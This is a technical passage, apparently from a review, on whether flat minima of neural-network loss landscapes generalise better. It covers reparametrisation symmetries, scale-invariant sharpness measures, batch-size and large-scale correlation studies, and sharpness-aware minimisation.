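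The finite-scale trace often does better, possibly because confident predictions lower the curvature at a minimum. With two classes, a training loss of 0.01 corresponds to a probability of about 0.99 for the correct label, and a loss of 0.001 to about 0.999. The curvature with respect to the network's output is about ten times smaller at the lower loss. Networks with these two losses would both pass the limit on training loss, and their ordinary traces might differ mainly because one is more confident. Larger noise makes some predictions uncertain or wrong, so it tests how much disturbance they can withstand. Cheng and colleagues do not test this explanation.

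Even if the finite-scale number predicts generalisation better, it cannot replace the trace in formulas that need actual curvature, such as the one for the largest trace at which SGD remains stable. The PAC-Bayes argument instead uses the training loss averaged over noise of a stated size, which need not be small. Cheng and colleagues' results therefore fit that argument better than they fit a claim about curvature at the minimum, but they do not test the bound itself. Their noise is proportional to each weight, so the complexity term would no longer be the simple ‖w‖²/(2σ²).

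Their results also do not justify fitting a parabola from −1 to 1 along an unscaled Gaussian direction. At σ = 0.50, the noise on a typical weight is half the weight's size, whereas a step of 1 along an unscaled direction can add noise ten times the weight's size. Over a wide window, the fitted c is a weighted comparison of losses more than 0.58r from the centre with losses closer in. The average rise in loss at a stated noise level is a clearer measure of finite-scale sharpness. For the trace, the window should be narrow enough that halving it barely changes the estimate.

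## Why identical networks can have different curvature

Two networks can give the same output for every input and still have very different curvatures. A network with one input, one hidden ReLU unit and two weights is enough to show this:

f(x) = w₂ × relu(w₁x)

Suppose the only training example has input 1 and label 1, and the loss is half the squared error. When w₁ is positive, the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², so any two positive weights whose product is 1, such as (1, 1) or (10, 0.1), fit the example perfectly. Both of these networks return x for every positive x and 0 for every negative x, so they have the same loss on any test set.

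At these minima, the curvature along a direction η is (w₂η₁ + w₁η₂)², and the trace is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for (1, 1) and 100.01 for (10, 0.1). This reflects a real difference in sensitivity, since adding 0.01 to w₂ changes the output for input 1 by 0.01 in the first network and by 0.1 in the second. Moving the weights along the curve w₁w₂ = 1 doesn't change the loss, so one eigenvalue is zero and the trace equals the largest eigenvalue.

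### How rescaling defeats measures of flatness

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, turned this into a general objection. In any ReLU network, one can multiply the weights of one layer by a positive number k and divide those of the next layer by k without changing the outputs. This divides the first layer's block of the Hessian by k² and multiplies the next layer's block by k². If the two blocks have traces T₁ and T₂, their sum becomes

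T₁/k² + k²T₂

which has no upper limit. Every minimum with a nonzero Hessian therefore has an equivalent network whose trace and top eigenvalue are as large as one likes. However well a flat network generalises, some very sharp network generalises exactly as well.

Rescaling cannot make a network arbitrarily flat in the same way. When T₁ and T₂ are both positive, the sum is at least 2√(T₁T₂). In the example, this lower bound is 2, which the weights (1, 1) already reach.

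Counting the steep directions does not help either. In a network with several layers, we can divide the weights of every layer except the smallest by k, then scale up the smallest layer's weights to compensate, without changing the network's output. Dinh and colleagues prove that this can make all but at most n of the nonzero eigenvalues arbitrarily large, where n is the number of weights in the smallest layer. In the digit classifier, that layer has only 1,000 of the 266,000 weights.

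The largest rise in loss within a radius ρ fails as a measure of sharpness because rescaling can bring a layer's weights within ρ of zero. At the weights (0.1, 10), a displacement of length 0.1 can set w₁ to zero, which makes the output always 0 and the loss 0.5. At (1, 1), where the network computes the same function, the worst displacement of that length raises the loss by only 0.011.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described a flat minimum as a large connected region of low loss. Dinh and colleagues prove that, by this definition, every minimum of a network with one hidden layer is infinitely flat unless one of its layers is all zeros. In the example, the loss stays below 0.005 wherever w₁w₂ is between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip is 0.2/w₁ wide, so its area between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = M is 0.2 × ln M, which grows without limit. Measuring the volume only along straight lines from the minimum avoids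 the long curved strip. But rescaling still multiplies that volume by k to the power n₁ − n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of weights in the two layers.

Dinh and colleagues could not find a similar problem for a version of the worst rise computed only over a random subspace. Fitted curvature does have this problem. For example, along a Gaussian line through (10, 0.1), the fitted curvature is (0.1η₁ + 10η₂)², which averages 100.01.

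The arguments from description length and PAC-Bayes still hold in a weaker form. Dinh and colleagues point out that the KL divergence does not depend on the choice of parameters, provided the prior and the noise change along with the weights. With a fixed Gaussian prior, the term ‖w‖²/(2σ²) is about 50 times as large for (10, 0.1) as for (1, 1). But one can rescale the weights (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) before computing the bound, so a poor bound for one set of weights is not evidence that the function generalizes poorly.

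Some symmetries do not affect curvature. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) also covers swapping hidden units, which leaves the function unchanged. A swap only reorders the weights, so the eigenvalues of the Hessian stay the same.

### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation introduces a stronger symmetry. It divides a unit's output by the standard deviation of that output over the batch, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by k has no effect, and no other layer has to compensate. If L(kw) = L(w) for every positive k, differentiating twice gives

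H(kw) = H(w)/k²

Doubling the weights divides their curvature by four and halving them multiplies it by four, so rescaling here can make a minimum arbitrarily flat or arbitrarily sharp. Dinh and colleagues draw the same conclusion for weight normalisation, a related method that stores the length and direction of each weight vector separately. There, rescaling can reduce even the random-subspace version of the worst rise to almost nothing.

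### Scaling the perturbation to the weights

A natural repair is to disturb large weights more than small ones. Filter normalisation, which Li and colleagues introduced for their plots, takes a Gaussian direction d and rescales the part that belongs to each filter f:

d_f ← (d_f / ‖d_f‖) × ‖w_f‖

In the two-weight network, each weight is its own filter, so the direction becomes (±w₁, ±w₂) with random signs. At both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), the curvature along this direction is 4 if the signs match and 0 if they differ, for an average of 2.

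Adaptive sharpness instead scales the noise by each weight, so the direction is (w₁z₁, w₂z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal numbers. The curvature is then (w₁w₂)²(z₁ + z₂)², which averages 2 for both networks because w₁w₂ = 1. In general, the average is the sum of wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ over all weights. When rescaling multiplies wᵢ by k, it divides Hᵢᵢ by k², so wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ stays the same.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, define adaptive sharpness as the worst rise instead of the average:

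maximum of L(w + δ) − L(w), subject to Σᵢ (δᵢ/wᵢ)² ≤ ρ²

Rescaling does not change the measure, because it stretches the allowed region by the same factors as the weights, and the region therefore contains exactly the same functions as before.

Relative flatness, which Petzka and colleagues proposed, treats one layer at a time. As *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes it, the measure weights each part of the curvature by the sizes and alignment of the weight vectors:

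Σᵢⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ × trace(Hᵢⱼ)

Here wᵢ is the vector of incoming weights of unit i, ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ is the dot product of wᵢ and wⱼ, and Hᵢⱼ is the Hessian block for units i and j. An earlier measure, from *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), multiplies the squared norm of a layer's weights by the largest eigenvalue of that layer's Hessian.

| Measure | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (10, 0.1) |
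|---|---|---|
| Trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Worst rise, radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.500 |
| Average curvature, filter-normalised | 2 | 2 |
| Average curvature, adaptive | 2 | 2 |
| Worst adaptive rise, radius 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Relative flatness of either layer | 1 | 1 |

Filter normalisation works for batch normalisation and for rescaling whole layers, but not always for rescaling single units. Suppose two hidden units have incoming weights (1, 1) and outgoing weights (0.5, 0.5), fitted to the same example. The average filter-normalised curvature is 1. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but raises the average to 13.25. The two outgoing weights form one filter, and the rescaling shrinks only one of them, so the noise on that weight is now far too large relative to its size. Kwon and colleagues list filter-wise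 scaling among the methods that cancel such changes, but only weight-by-weight scaling always does, and in this example it keeps the average at 1.

The weight-by-weight version has its own practical problems. It leaves a weight of zero undisturbed, which matters for pruned networks. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to every |wᵢ| for stability, but this slightly breaks the invariance. With a constant of 0.01, the averages for the two-weight networks become 2.04 and 2.21. Their generalisation bound is also only partly invariant, because it includes a term that grows with the ordinary weight norm.

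Kwon and colleagues also tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts the generalisation gap better than ordinary sharpness does. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank networks in the same order and −1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Over networks that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, the correlation with the gap was 0.17 for ordinary sharpness and 0.64 for adaptive sharpness. When only weight decay varied, using adaptive sharpness raised the correlation from −0.30 to 0.53, as one would expect if weight decay had distorted the ordinary measure by changing the size of the weights. When only dropout varied, using adaptive sharpness lowered the correlation from 0.10 to −0.09.

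### Shifts in the last layer

Classifiers turn their final outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between outputs. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class therefore leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Adaptive sharpness does not correct for this shift because it corrects only for changes of scale.

The table shows a last layer with two classes and a single input of 1. All three sets of weights give the probabilities 0.88 and 0.12.

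| Weights | Trace | Average adaptive curvature | Relative flatness | Common proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| (2, 0) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.84 |
| (11, 9) | 0.21 | 21 | 0.42 | 42 |

The ordinary trace handles this symmetry correctly, and so does relative flatness. The last column is an upper bound that some researchers use in place of relative flatness because it is easy to compute. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, gives both formulas for a last layer with weights W, input h and probabilities p:

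relative flatness = ‖h‖² × trace(WᵀPW), where P = diag(p) − ppᵀ

proxy = ‖W‖² × ‖h‖² × (1 − ‖p‖²)

Opazo proves that adding the same vector to every class's weights can make the proxy arbitrarily large without changing the probabilities or the exact relative flatness. Subtracting the mean of the class weights from each class removes this ambiguity and gives the proxy's lowest value for that function. The standard convention of setting one reference class's weights to zero gives twice that value, on average over the choice of class. Even the lowest value can be a loose bound. For ten small transformers trained on modular addition, it was 103 to 108 times the exact relative flatness.

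The ambiguity affects training if the proxy is used as a penalty, as Han and colleagues did in 2025 to test whether flatness is necessary for generalisation. Updates then change the outputs of two equivalent networks differently, and for three or more classes, adjusting the strength of the penalty generally cannot fix this. Opazo compared 45 pairs of equivalent networks, shifting one network in each pair until its proxy was 100 times as large. After one update, the two networks in every pair gave different outputs. With the centred proxy, their outputs still matched almost to numerical precision. Longer training runs did not settle whether relative flatness is necessary for generalisation.

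Walter and colleagues also used the proxy to derive a limit on how much the loss can rise when the input changes slightly. In a separate proof, Opazo shows that the loss can exceed this limit. The derivation leaves out the slope of the loss because it assumes the slope is zero at a minimum, but only the average slope over the training set is zero there. Opazo takes three examples with the same input, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best classifier gives class 1 a probability of 2/3, so the loss of each example still has a slope. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss of an example labelled 1 by 0.0023, more than 210 times the supposed limit. This error would remain even if the proxy did not depend on shifts.

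### Symmetries inside attention layers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a larger symmetry. The scores in their attention layers depend on a query matrix Q and a key matrix K only through the product QKᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, replacing Q with QA⁻¹ and K with KAᵀ leaves that product unchanged. *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) describes the special case in which A is a rotation. The matrices that produce and combine the layer's outputs have the same symmetry. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) calculate that the two symmetries together make half the weights redundant in a layer whose four matrices are all square. Most transformers divide each layer into several heads with narrower matrices, which lowers the redundant share to about 4% with 12 heads.

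Adaptive sharpness does not correct for this, because A mixes weights instead of scaling them one by one. With a score of q₁k₁ + q₂k₂, a target of 1 and the squared loss used above, the trace and the average adaptive curvature are both 2 when q and k are both (1, 0). Rotating q and k by 45 degrees changes both to (0.71, 0.71). The score and the trace stay the same, but the average adaptive curvature falls to 1, so in this case adaptive sharpness introduces an ambiguity that the plain trace does not have.

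Da Silva and colleagues propose a measure called geodesic sharpness. It leaves out displacements that merely move along the symmetry, and it gives a displacement (ΔQ, ΔK) the squared length

trace((QᵀQ)⁻¹ ΔQᵀΔQ) + trace((KᵀK)⁻¹ ΔKᵀΔK)

in which A cancels. It then searches for the worst rise along geodesics, the equivalent of straight lines in this geometry. In the two-weight ReLU network, a geodesic multiplies both weights by the same factor, and the worst rise at radius 0.1 is 0.0115 for both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). For attention layers there is no known exact formula for the geodesics, so da Silva and colleagues approximate them to second order. A first-order approximation leads back to the existing adaptive measures.

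They tested a second way of measuring length as well. The table gives Kendall's correlation between each measure and the generalisation gap.

| Networks | Adaptive sharpness | Geodesic sharpness, two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 50 linear networks on artificial data | −0.68 | −0.83, −0.86 |
| 72 transformers classifying photographs | −0.41 | −0.71, −0.70 |
| 35 transformers classifying pairs of sentences | 0.06 | 0.28, 0.38 |

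Accounting for the symmetry made every correlation stronger, but in two of the three groups the sharper networks generalised better. Da Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limited use for prediction until someone explains why the correlation's sign changes from task to task. Symmetries are therefore at most part of the reason studies of sharpness disagree.

A network can be rewritten in ways that no list of symmetries covers. Suppose a loss has two minima, at w = 1 and w = 8, both with curvature 1. If we store u instead of w, where w = u³, the minima are at u = 1 and u = 2, and their curvatures are 9 and 144. The network can still compute the same functions, but one minimum is now 16 times as sharp as the other. Dinh and colleagues conclude that a link between curvature and generalisation is meaningless unless the parametrisation is specified.

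### Confidence

Confident predictions also lower the curvature of the logistic loss, which is p(1 − p) for a predicted probability p. A more confident network computes a different function, even if it predicts the same classes, so this is not a symmetry. For example, a classifier with one weight w might be trained with this loss on examples with input 1 and label 1, then tested on examples of which 10% have the opposite label.

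| | w = 2 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted class | 0.881 | 0.993 |
| Curvature | 0.105 | 0.0066 |
| Training loss | 0.127 | 0.007 |
| Test loss | 0.327 | 0.507 |
| Test accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The classifier with w = 5 is 16 times as flat as the one with w = 2, but its generalisation gap is larger (0.5 instead of 0.2) because it is more confident when it is wrong. Scaling the noise to the weight reduces the difference in curvature but does not remove it, since w²p(1 − p) is 0.42 at w = 2 and 0.17 at w = 5.

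*Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) argues that the same thing happens in deep networks. When the training loss is low, the curvature of the usual classification loss is roughly a polynomial in the weights multiplied by a factor that shrinks exponentially as the outputs grow. For three layers with one weight each, all equal to w, the loss is about e^(−w³) and the Hessian trace is about 3w⁴e^(−w³). Increasing w from 1.5 to 2 reduces the trace from 0.52 to 0.016. Weight decay keeps the weights small, so it should produce sharper minima, but it usually improves generalisation.

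The experiments agree with this prediction. When Granziol raised the weight-decay coefficient from 0 to 0.0005 in logistic regression on handwritten digits, validation accuracy rose from 93.48% to 94.08% and the top eigenvalue from 12.3 to 15.8. The penalty itself adds far too little curvature to explain the larger eigenvalue. For PreResNet-164, an image classifier trained on 100 classes of photographs, weight decay raised validation accuracy from 73.1% to 77.4%, while a sharpness measure based on the squared eigenvalues became 60 times as large. In a wider network, weight decay made the top eigenvalue almost 30 times as large and raised accuracy by more than five percentage points.

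Batch normalisation probably explains part of these larger effects. The deep image classifiers use it, so shrinking their weights raises the curvature even if their confidence stays the same. Making the weights 5.5 times smaller would be enough for a thirtyfold increase. In logistic regression, which has no batch normalisation, the top eigenvalue rose by only 29%. The extra sharpness itself does not improve generalisation in any of these experiments. Weight decay changes both sharpness and generalisation, so the flatter of two networks is not always the one that generalises better.

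### Whether training produces rescaled networks

A common reply to Dinh and colleagues, made by Granziol among others, is that nobody trains a network and then multiplies one of its layers by 10. Granziol adds that rescaling changes the gradient as much as the Hessian, yet gradient descent still finds good networks. This comparison is only partly convincing, because gradient descent needs a useful direction from its current position, while a flatness measure has to rank trained networks against each other.

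The point about training is stronger, as the two-weight network shows. Each small step of gradient descent changes w₁ in proportion to w₂ and w₂ in proportion to w₁, which keeps w₁² − w₂² almost constant. Starting from (0.5, 0.3), training ends near (1.04, 0.96), where the trace is 2.006. To end at (10, 0.1), training would have to start with w₁ at about 10 or more. Weight decay also favours balanced weights, since ‖w‖² is 2 at (1, 1) and 100.01 at (10, 0.1). Gradient descent becomes unstable at learning rates above 0.02 at (10, 0.1) and above 1 at (1, 1).

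Opazo found something similar for shifts in the last layer. In five image classifiers trained normally, the proxy began only 10% to 12% above its centred value, and weight decay brought it closer to that value. So differences in curvature among networks trained with the same architecture and settings need not come from arbitrary rescaling.

The reply fails when the training settings differ, because different settings can systematically change the size of the weights. Li and colleagues trained a nine-layer image classifier with batch normalisation, using batches of 128 or 8,192 photographs, and plotted the loss along the straight line between the two solutions. Without weight decay, the small-batch solution looked wide and the large-batch solution looked sharp. With weight decay, the reverse was true. The small-batch network had the lower test error both times.

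The size of the weights explains the reversal. With 50,000 photographs, each pass through the data takes about 391 updates with small batches and about 7 with large ones. Weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every update, so the small-batch network ended up with much smaller weights, which made it look sharper. Without weight decay, the small-batch network had the larger weights. When Li and colleagues used filter-normalised random directions, the differences in sharpness became much smaller, and the large-batch solutions were slightly sharper and had higher test errors.

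## Whether flatter networks do generalise better

Symmetries and overconfidence can change a network's curvature without improving its predictions. Flatness could still correlate with good generalisation among networks trained in ordinary ways, and many experiments have tested whether it does.

The claim that flatter networks generalise better can mean several things. It may describe a correlation, so that among similar trained networks the flatter ones tend to generalise better. It may mean that flatness is sufficient for good generalisation, so that the flattest networks always generalise well, or that it is necessary, so that no sharp network does. It may also mean that flatness is a cause, so that making a network flatter would improve it. Comparing trained networks can reveal a correlation, or counterexamples to sufficiency or necessity. Showing that flatness is a cause requires an experiment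 that changes only flatness, which no training method quite does.

### Large and small batches

Networks trained with large batches often do worse on new data than those trained with small batches. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, linked this to sharpness. They trained six networks to classify handwritten digits, speech sounds or photographs. They ran each network five times with batches of 256 examples and five times with batches of a tenth of the training set, continuing every run until the loss stopped falling.

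Their sharpness measure is the worst rise in the training loss when each weight wᵢ may change by at most ε(|wᵢ| + 1):

sharpness = 100 × (highest loss found − L(w)) / (1 + L(w))

The search for the highest loss stops after ten iterations, so it may miss the true maximum. The table gives the averages for ε = 0.001, with the small-batch value on the left of each cell.

| Network | Test accuracy (%) | Sharpness |
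|---|---|---|
| Digits | 98.0 → 97.8 | 1.2 → 205 |
| Speech | 64.0 → 59.5 | 1.4 → 311 |
| Photographs, 10 classes, shallow | 80.0 → 77.3 | 29 → 707 |
| Photographs, 10 classes, deep | 89.2 → 87.3 | 8.7 → 925 |
| Photographs, 100 classes, shallow | 49.6 → 46.5 | 30 → 259 |
| Photographs, 100 classes, deep | 63.1 → 57.8 | 13 → 422 |

If the training loss is close to zero, a sharpness of 925 means that changing each weight by about 0.001 can raise the loss by about 9. The large-batch networks were sharper and less accurate in all six cases, but larger differences in sharpness did not come with larger differences in accuracy. For digits, sharpness rose 167-fold and accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, whereas for the shallow network with 100 classes, sharpness rose only ninefold and accuracy fell by 3.1 points.

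Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around large-batch minima rose steeply only within a small subspace, with perhaps 5% of the dimensions. Large-batch minima were still sharper than small-batch ones when they limited the search to random subspaces of 100 dimensions, where the sharpness of the shallow ten-class network was 2.2 with small batches and 137 with large ones.

Changing the batch size also changes the size of the weights, and this measure hardly corrects for that. It allows a typical weight of 0.02 to change by up to 0.00102, and if all the weights were half as large, it would still allow a change of up to 0.00101. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, adding weight decay made the small-batch solution look sharper than the large-batch one, although the small-batch solution generalised better with and without weight decay.

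Training with large batches also makes far fewer updates in each pass through the data. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) also mentions an observation that small-batch training takes the weights further from their starting values. *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, reports later work that attributed the whole accuracy gap to the small number of updates and removed it by adjusting that number. When the learning rate was scaled up in proportion to the batch size and raised gradually at the start, training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, lost no accuracy at batch sizes of up to 8,192.

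Keskar and colleagues also narrowed the accuracy gap with data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the examples, and with two other methods, but the large-batch networks still reached relatively sharp minima. The batch-size experiments therefore support a correlation between sharpness and worse generalisation under particular training conditions, but they do not show that large batches generalise worse because their minima are sharp.

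### Averages over many networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) varied many more settings in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and tested how well more than 40 measures predicted generalisation. Some of the best predictors were sharpness measures, especially those that scaled the perturbation to the size of the weights. These results gave much broader support for a correlation, though all the networks classified small images.

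Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages over so many comparisons can hide failures. Suppose a measure ranks 95% of pairs correctly when any of four settings changes, but only 10% when a fifth one changes. Its average is still 78%, even though reversing its predictions would work better when the fifth setting changes. They therefore wanted to judge a measure by its worst results across settings as well as its average.

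Pooling can even reverse a correlation. In this invented example, flatter networks do better within each group:

| Training | Sharpness of three networks | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 1, 2, 3 | 10, 11, 12 |
| With augmentation | 4, 5, 6 | 5, 6, 7 |

Kendall's correlation between sharpness and test error is 1 within each group but −0.2 over all six networks, so whether flatness appears to help depends on which networks one compares. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox.

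### Larger networks and the learning rate

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the hypothesis on transformers and larger datasets. They looked for a strong correlation between sharpness and test error, or at least evidence that the flattest networks generalise well. They compared only networks with the same architecture and measured sharpness on the same training examples.

Their main measure was a worst-case version of adaptive sharpness in which each weight may change by at most a fraction ρ of its own size. For the ImageNet classifiers, ρ was 0.002, or 0.2%. They averaged the measure over sets of 256 training examples because earlier work had found that small sets gave better predictions. They also computed a version that divides a network's outputs for each image by their standard deviation across the classes. This removes the effect of scaling up the outputs, which would make a network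 more confident and so flatter.

The first group was 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. They differed in augmentation, weight decay and whether training switched off random units or layers. With normalised outputs, sharpness separated the networks trained with units or layers switched off from the rest, but the two clusters did not differ clearly in test error. Without normalisation, the flattest networks tended to have the highest test error.

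The second group consisted of networks that other researchers had made by fine-tuning CLIP, a model trained on a much larger set of images, to classify ImageNet photographs. Sharpness did not predict which of 72 of these networks had the lowest error on ordinary test photographs. On shifted data, such as sketches and artistic renderings of the same kinds of object, the flatter networks consistently did worse.

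Andriushchenko and colleagues trace this to the learning rate. Networks fine-tuned with a higher learning rate were flatter but had moved further from CLIP's original features, which coped better with unusual images. When a ResNet is trained from scratch, a high learning rate often improves generalisation, so flatness looks beneficial. Sharpness reflected the learning rate in both situations, but the learning rate affected test error differently.

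The third group was 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another and differing only in their random seed. The copies did almost equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their error ranged from 45% to 95% on one set of sentences designed to expose shortcuts. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04, even on that set.

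Many of the ImageNet networks had not fully fitted their training data, and away from a minimum the worst rise in loss depends on the slope as well as the curvature. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore trained 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and kept only those with a training error of at most 1%. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter networks did better, but across all the ResNets the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with the other. For vision transformers, the correlation was −0.68 when the outputs were not normalised. Other measures, 12 in all, led to similar conclusions.

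Flatness correlates with better generalisation among ResNets trained in closely matched ways. Across more varied collections of networks, the correlation can vanish or reverse, and the flattest network does not reliably generalise well. Cheng and colleagues got better results with larger perturbations and a second measure of complexity, so a more complicated rule might work, but their results do not support ranking networks by flatness alone.

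Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a simple model in which the best measure depends on the data. It multiplies each input by two weights, uᵢ and vᵢ, so its predictions depend only on the coefficients βᵢ = uᵢvᵢ. With suitably scaled perturbations and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, the average sharpness at a minimum is proportional to the sum of the |βᵢ|, and the worst-case sharpness to the largest |βᵢ|. For example, the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0) have a sum of 1 and a largest value of 1, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have a sum of 2 and a largest value of 0.5. The first minimum is therefore flatter by average sharpness, and the second by worst-case sharpness.

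A small sum is a better sign of good generalisation than a small maximum when only a few inputs affect the correct answer, and the reverse is true when all the inputs matter about equally. In 200 such models trained on a task where 90% of the true coefficients were zero, the correlation between the average measure and the test loss was about 0.8. But choosing that measure requires knowing beforehand that most of the coefficients are zero.

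### Better networks at sharper minima

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) made a more controlled comparison in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*. For each of ten random seeds, they trained networks from identical starting weights on the same data in the same order. They changed only the regularisation, meaning the methods used to improve generalisation: weight decay, augmentation and SAM, alone or in combination. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Despite the name, higher relative flatness means a sharper network. Calibration error is the average difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy.

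| Training | Test accuracy (%) | Training accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0 | 100.0 | 0.186 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1 | 100.0 | 0.174 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4 | 100.0 | 0.108 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2 | 100.0 | 0.096 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6 | 99.0 | 0.077 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8 | 97.7 | 0.014 | 4,971 |

The baseline networks were the flattest and the least accurate. The networks with the best results were also better calibrated, made fewer errors on blurred or otherwise corrupted images, and agreed with each other more often. Findings were similar with two other sharpness measures, and in experiments with 100 classes of photographs and with VGG and vision transformer networks.

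Confidence on the training data may explain much of the difference for augmentation. The baseline's training loss was about 0.0001, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.99% for the correct label. A network that misclassifies 1% of its training images gives the correct labels of those images a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007. That is 70 times the baseline's, and the curvature of the loss is much higher when predictions are less certain. The comparison matches the networks' starting points but not how closely they end up fitting the data.

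Weight decay gives a simpler counterexample. It raised relative flatness from 35 to 60 but barely changed test accuracy, so sharpness can change without visibly affecting accuracy.

Mason-Williams and colleagues propose that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. In a small test, they trained networks to separate two concentric rings of points and moved the rings closer together. All the networks still classified every test point correctly, but those trained on closer rings were sharper. Networks that memorised random labels in the same task were far sharper still. A sharp minimum can come from a fine but correct boundary between classes or from memorised noise, and curvature alone does not distinguish the two.

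Mason-Williams and colleagues' evidence from random labels on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. Networks trained on randomised labels looked sharper, but the sharpness of all the networks was measured using the original labels. A network that has memorised wrong labels is not at a minimum of the loss on the original ones. One of the measures, the Fisher–Rao norm, also depends on the slope of the loss, and it rose from 0.03 to 283, while relative flatness rose only from 34 to 47.

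Fan and colleagues measured basin volumes and found that more training data can also lead to better networks at sharper minima. Networks trained on all 60,000 handwritten digits reached 97.7% test accuracy, compared with 67.5% for those trained on only 60, but had smaller basins in the loss landscape of the 60 digits. The average and shortest distances to the edge of the basin were also mostly smaller for the better networks, so the result does not depend on the volume estimate alone. Rescaling whole layers does not explain the result either, because they scaled the perturbations to the size of the filters.

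Basins also shrank as the training set grew when Fan and colleagues measured each network on its own training set. For digits, the longest distance fell roughly as the number of examples to the power −0.18, so a thousand times as much data reduced it to about 28% of its original length. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the power was −0.23, which gives 20% for the same increase in data.

These results show that good generalisation does not always require a flatter minimum than the alternatives. Fan and colleagues defend the narrower claim that flatter minima usually generalise better when the training data stay the same. Their batch-size experiments are consistent with this claim, but Mason-Williams and colleagues' regularised networks are not, at least by the measures they use.

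### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2021) designed SAM to find weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g at the current weights w.
2. Step uphill by a fixed radius ρ, to w + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient g′ there.
4. Return to w and update the weights to w − ηg′, where η is the learning rate.

The step uphill is a quick way to approximate the worst point within the radius. SAM computes two gradients per update instead of one, so training takes roughly twice as long.

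The two-weight network with the loss ½(w₁w₂ − 1)² shows how this can reduce sharpness. At (2, 0.6) the gradient is (0.12, 0.40). With ρ = 0.1, the uphill step leads to (2.03, 0.70), where the gradient is (0.29, 0.83). With a learning rate of 0.1, an ordinary update lowers w₁² − w₂² from 3.640 to 3.639, while the SAM update lowers it to 3.620. Over many updates, SAM brings the two weights closer in size, which lowers the trace.

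SAM does improve accuracy. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, it added 7.4 percentage points to the baseline and 2.2 points to networks that already used augmentation. With 100 classes, the gains were 2.6 and 0.8 points. They also varied the radius:

| Radius ρ | Test accuracy (%) | Training accuracy (%) | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no SAM) | 72.0 | 100.0 | 35 |
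| 0.0025 | 73.3 | 100.0 | 22 |
| 0.005 | 74.2 | 100.0 | 58 |
| 0.025 | 77.4 | 100.0 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 79.4 | 100.0 | 75 |
| 0.25 | 83.5 | 93.3 | 4,876 |
| 0.5 | 62.9 | 64.5 | 4,156 |

Only the smallest radius made the network flatter by this measure, and it improved accuracy by just 1.3 points. The radius with the best test accuracy gave a relative flatness 140 times the baseline's (higher values mean sharper). At that radius the network no longer fitted 7% of its training images, so lower confidence probably accounts for much of the increase in relative flatness. But at radii up to 0.05, the networks still fitted all the training images, and accuracy rose along with sharpness.

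Other results look more favourable to flatness. Fan and colleagues found that SAM led to larger basins and slightly better accuracy than ordinary training. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% and lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43. Whether SAM flattens a network seems to depend on the measure, the radius and the task. These disagreements are easier to understand given that SAM checks the loss in only one uphill direction per step, while basin volume depends on random directions and relative flatness depends on the curvature of one layer.

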